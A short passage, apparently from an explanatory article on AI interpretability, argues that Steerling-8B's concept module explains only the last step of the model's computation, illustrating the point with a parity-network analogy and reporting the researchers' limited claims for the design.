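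Even a complete list of concepts would explain only the last step of the model's computation. Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers before the concept module, and its design doesn't show how those layers detect a concept. Similarly, we could add a unit to the parity table network that reads the number of ones in the input from the 1,024 middle units, followed by a step that checks whether that number is odd. "The count is five, so the answer is odd" would accurately describe the last step, but the network would still get the count from a lookup table.

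Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. They offer a fixed interface for asking which concepts contributed to an output. To explain how the model activates those concepts, researchers would still have to search its 32 layers for circuits, as they do in other models. However, a named concept at the end would give them a definite starting point for tracing back.
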